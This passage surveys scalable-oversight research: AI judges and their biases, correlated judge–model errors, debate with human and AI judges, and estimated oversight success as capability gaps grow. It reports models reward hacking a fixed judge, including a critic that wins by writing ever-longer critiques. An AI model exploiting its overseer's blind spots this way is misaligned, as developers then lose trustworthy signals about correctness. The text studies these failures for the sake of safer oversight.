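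Some evidence suggests that a written reference makes people more consistent. In the CriticGPT project, contractors agreed more about which critique was better when they had a description of the known bug. A list also forces experts to settle some disagreements in advance, such as the one between the psychiatrists who applied different rules about disclaimers.

Giving people and a model the same criteria doesn't ensure that they apply them the same way. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), three researchers and an AI judge used one rubric to score 60 examples from 0 to 10. The correlation between the human and AI scores was only 0.34. They differed by just 0.75 points on average, but the scores must have varied so little across examples that a judge who gave every answer the same typical mark would have done about as well.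 The paper nevertheless describes the agreement as practically meaningful. Disagreement among the three researchers could also have lowered the correlation.

### Replacing the labeller with an AI judge

If a model can criticise an answer and grade it against a list, a developer may decide not to ask a labeller for the final verdict, but people still have a role. Yang and colleagues' survey of training beyond human supervision describes a ladder with five levels. At the bottom, people judge each output. Higher up, they build reusable evaluators, and at the top, the system produces its own tasks and rewards. Even there, people may supply the goals, initial data, tools, safety limits and independent audits. The levels differ in who does the recurring work, and a higher level isn't necessarily more reliable.

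Developers usually validate an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Research from 2023, cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time but favoured long answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. An overall agreement rate can hide systematic errors like these, which training would pass on to the new model.

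Checking an AI judge against human labels can't reveal mistakes that the labellers make too. The labels also cover only questions that people can judge, but developers most need an AI judge for the rest. A judge could agree with experts on every short proof and still accept flawed long ones, and the check would not detect this.

The judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it judges, since many models learn from similar text and developers often train one model on another's outputs. Suppose both models answer two-choice questions, each is right 80% of the time, and the judge approves any answer that matches its own. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions. If they share most of their errors, both might be wrong on 15%. The judge would approve 90% of answers instead of 68%, and the share of approved answers that are wrong would rise from 6% to 17%. A developer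 without the correct answers would see only the higher approval rate, which looks like an improvement.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) treats this similarity between capable models as a threat to oversight in general. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. Such evidence could come from running a program, planting known errors, or having experts check a random sample from scratch without seeing the judge's verdict. If the experts can establish the right answers, 200 random checks would be enough to measure a 15% error rate to within about five percentage points.

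Adding more judges helps little if they all make the same mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had panels of AI judges read a debate, discuss it and then give their verdicts. The researchers gave roughly half the judges on each panel instructions that included a false belief about the topic. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were 48% accurate after discussion, no better than panels of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed models from different developers. The judges on the mixed panels were also given varied demographic profiles, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain.

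Training tests an AI judge more severely than validation does, because the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) on mathematics problems. A stronger Gemini model wrote solutions and trained on the verdicts of a weaker one, the judge, which stayed fixed. The researchers used the correct answers only for evaluation. The judge's approval kept rising even after accuracy had started to fall, and its verdicts became a worse guide to which solutions were correct.

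They then trained the stronger model to play a second role, as a critic. If a share r of the judge's votes favoured the solution, the solver earned r and the critic earned 1 − r. With the critic, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the higher peak to a developer who has no correct answers to show when to stop training.

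The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but leaves little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers impose limits of this kind.

### How far oversight can reach

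Any of these methods will probably fail if the system is far enough ahead of its overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) tried to measure how quickly this happens by treating oversight as a contest between overseer and system. Ability is measured by Elo rating, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below their opponent is expected to win about 9% of the time.

The analysis uses separate ratings for general ability and for skill at a particular oversight task. Below some level of general ability, a model can't do the task at all, and above some higher level, further ability stops helping. Between those levels, oversight skill rises roughly linearly with general ability.

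Engels applied this to nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller steps make each stage easier but require more stages, and every stage has to work. If each of ten stages succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed about 60% of the time.

When the AI system was 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding hidden enemies), 10.0% for a game about hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a war game. The rates fell further when the system was stronger. Debate did best by a wide margin, but it still failed nearly half the time, which is far from safe. These results come from AI models playing games with clear winners, so they are better evidence of which methods keep working longest as the gap grows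 than of how often human overseers would succeed.

### Trials with people in 2026

Much of the recent evidence comes from weak models standing in for people, who may respond to help differently. The same study by Carro and colleagues also tested 507 people and found that debate helped them more consistently than it helped AI judges. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single adviser instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

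The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had made sure that about half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic. People who lost faith in their first answer and guessed again would also have improved. The group's final score corresponds to 53 correct answers out of 92, which is compatible with guessing, and the difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. A larger pool, which added people who read a debate before discussing it with others, gives better evidence that debate helps, with 61.3% answering correctly.

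This is far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported for human judges. Their debaters could quote a story and have a tool confirm the quotation, but the debaters in the new experiment had no such document, so readers had to decide whom to believe. The studies also used different questions and judges, but the contrast fits the earlier finding that debate helps most when it supplies evidence the judge lacks.

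A developer could get more reliable labels from these judges by using their confidence. People in the larger pool who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they gave only 28% of the verdicts. Group votes that combined individual verdicts, weighted by confidence, were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy further.

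AI judges gained less from the debates than people did. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Results from AI judges are therefore a poor guide to how people will respond to the same debate.

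Assistance seems to work better when people can check it against documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed requests for a court to rule against a debtor who had not responded. They checked seven requirements, including the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. On every requirement, the defects they reported with AI help were at least as likely to be real as those they reported without it. On six of the seven, they also found at least as many of the real defects. They sometimes relied on the assistant too much, but still caught most of its mistakes.

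*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested AI help that was sometimes wrong. Participants had to identify which legal provision a piece of online content broke. Some saw the AI system's recommendation with a conventional explanation, and others had "evaluative" help, which usually sets out the evidence for and against each option. When the system was right, accuracy was 86.7% with the conventional help and 82.0% with the evaluative help, a difference that could be due to chance. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with both, but significantly less with the evaluative help. The conventional help led to faster decisions when the system was right, so a company that pays labellers by the hour would have a reason to choose it, even though it protects them less against the system's errors.
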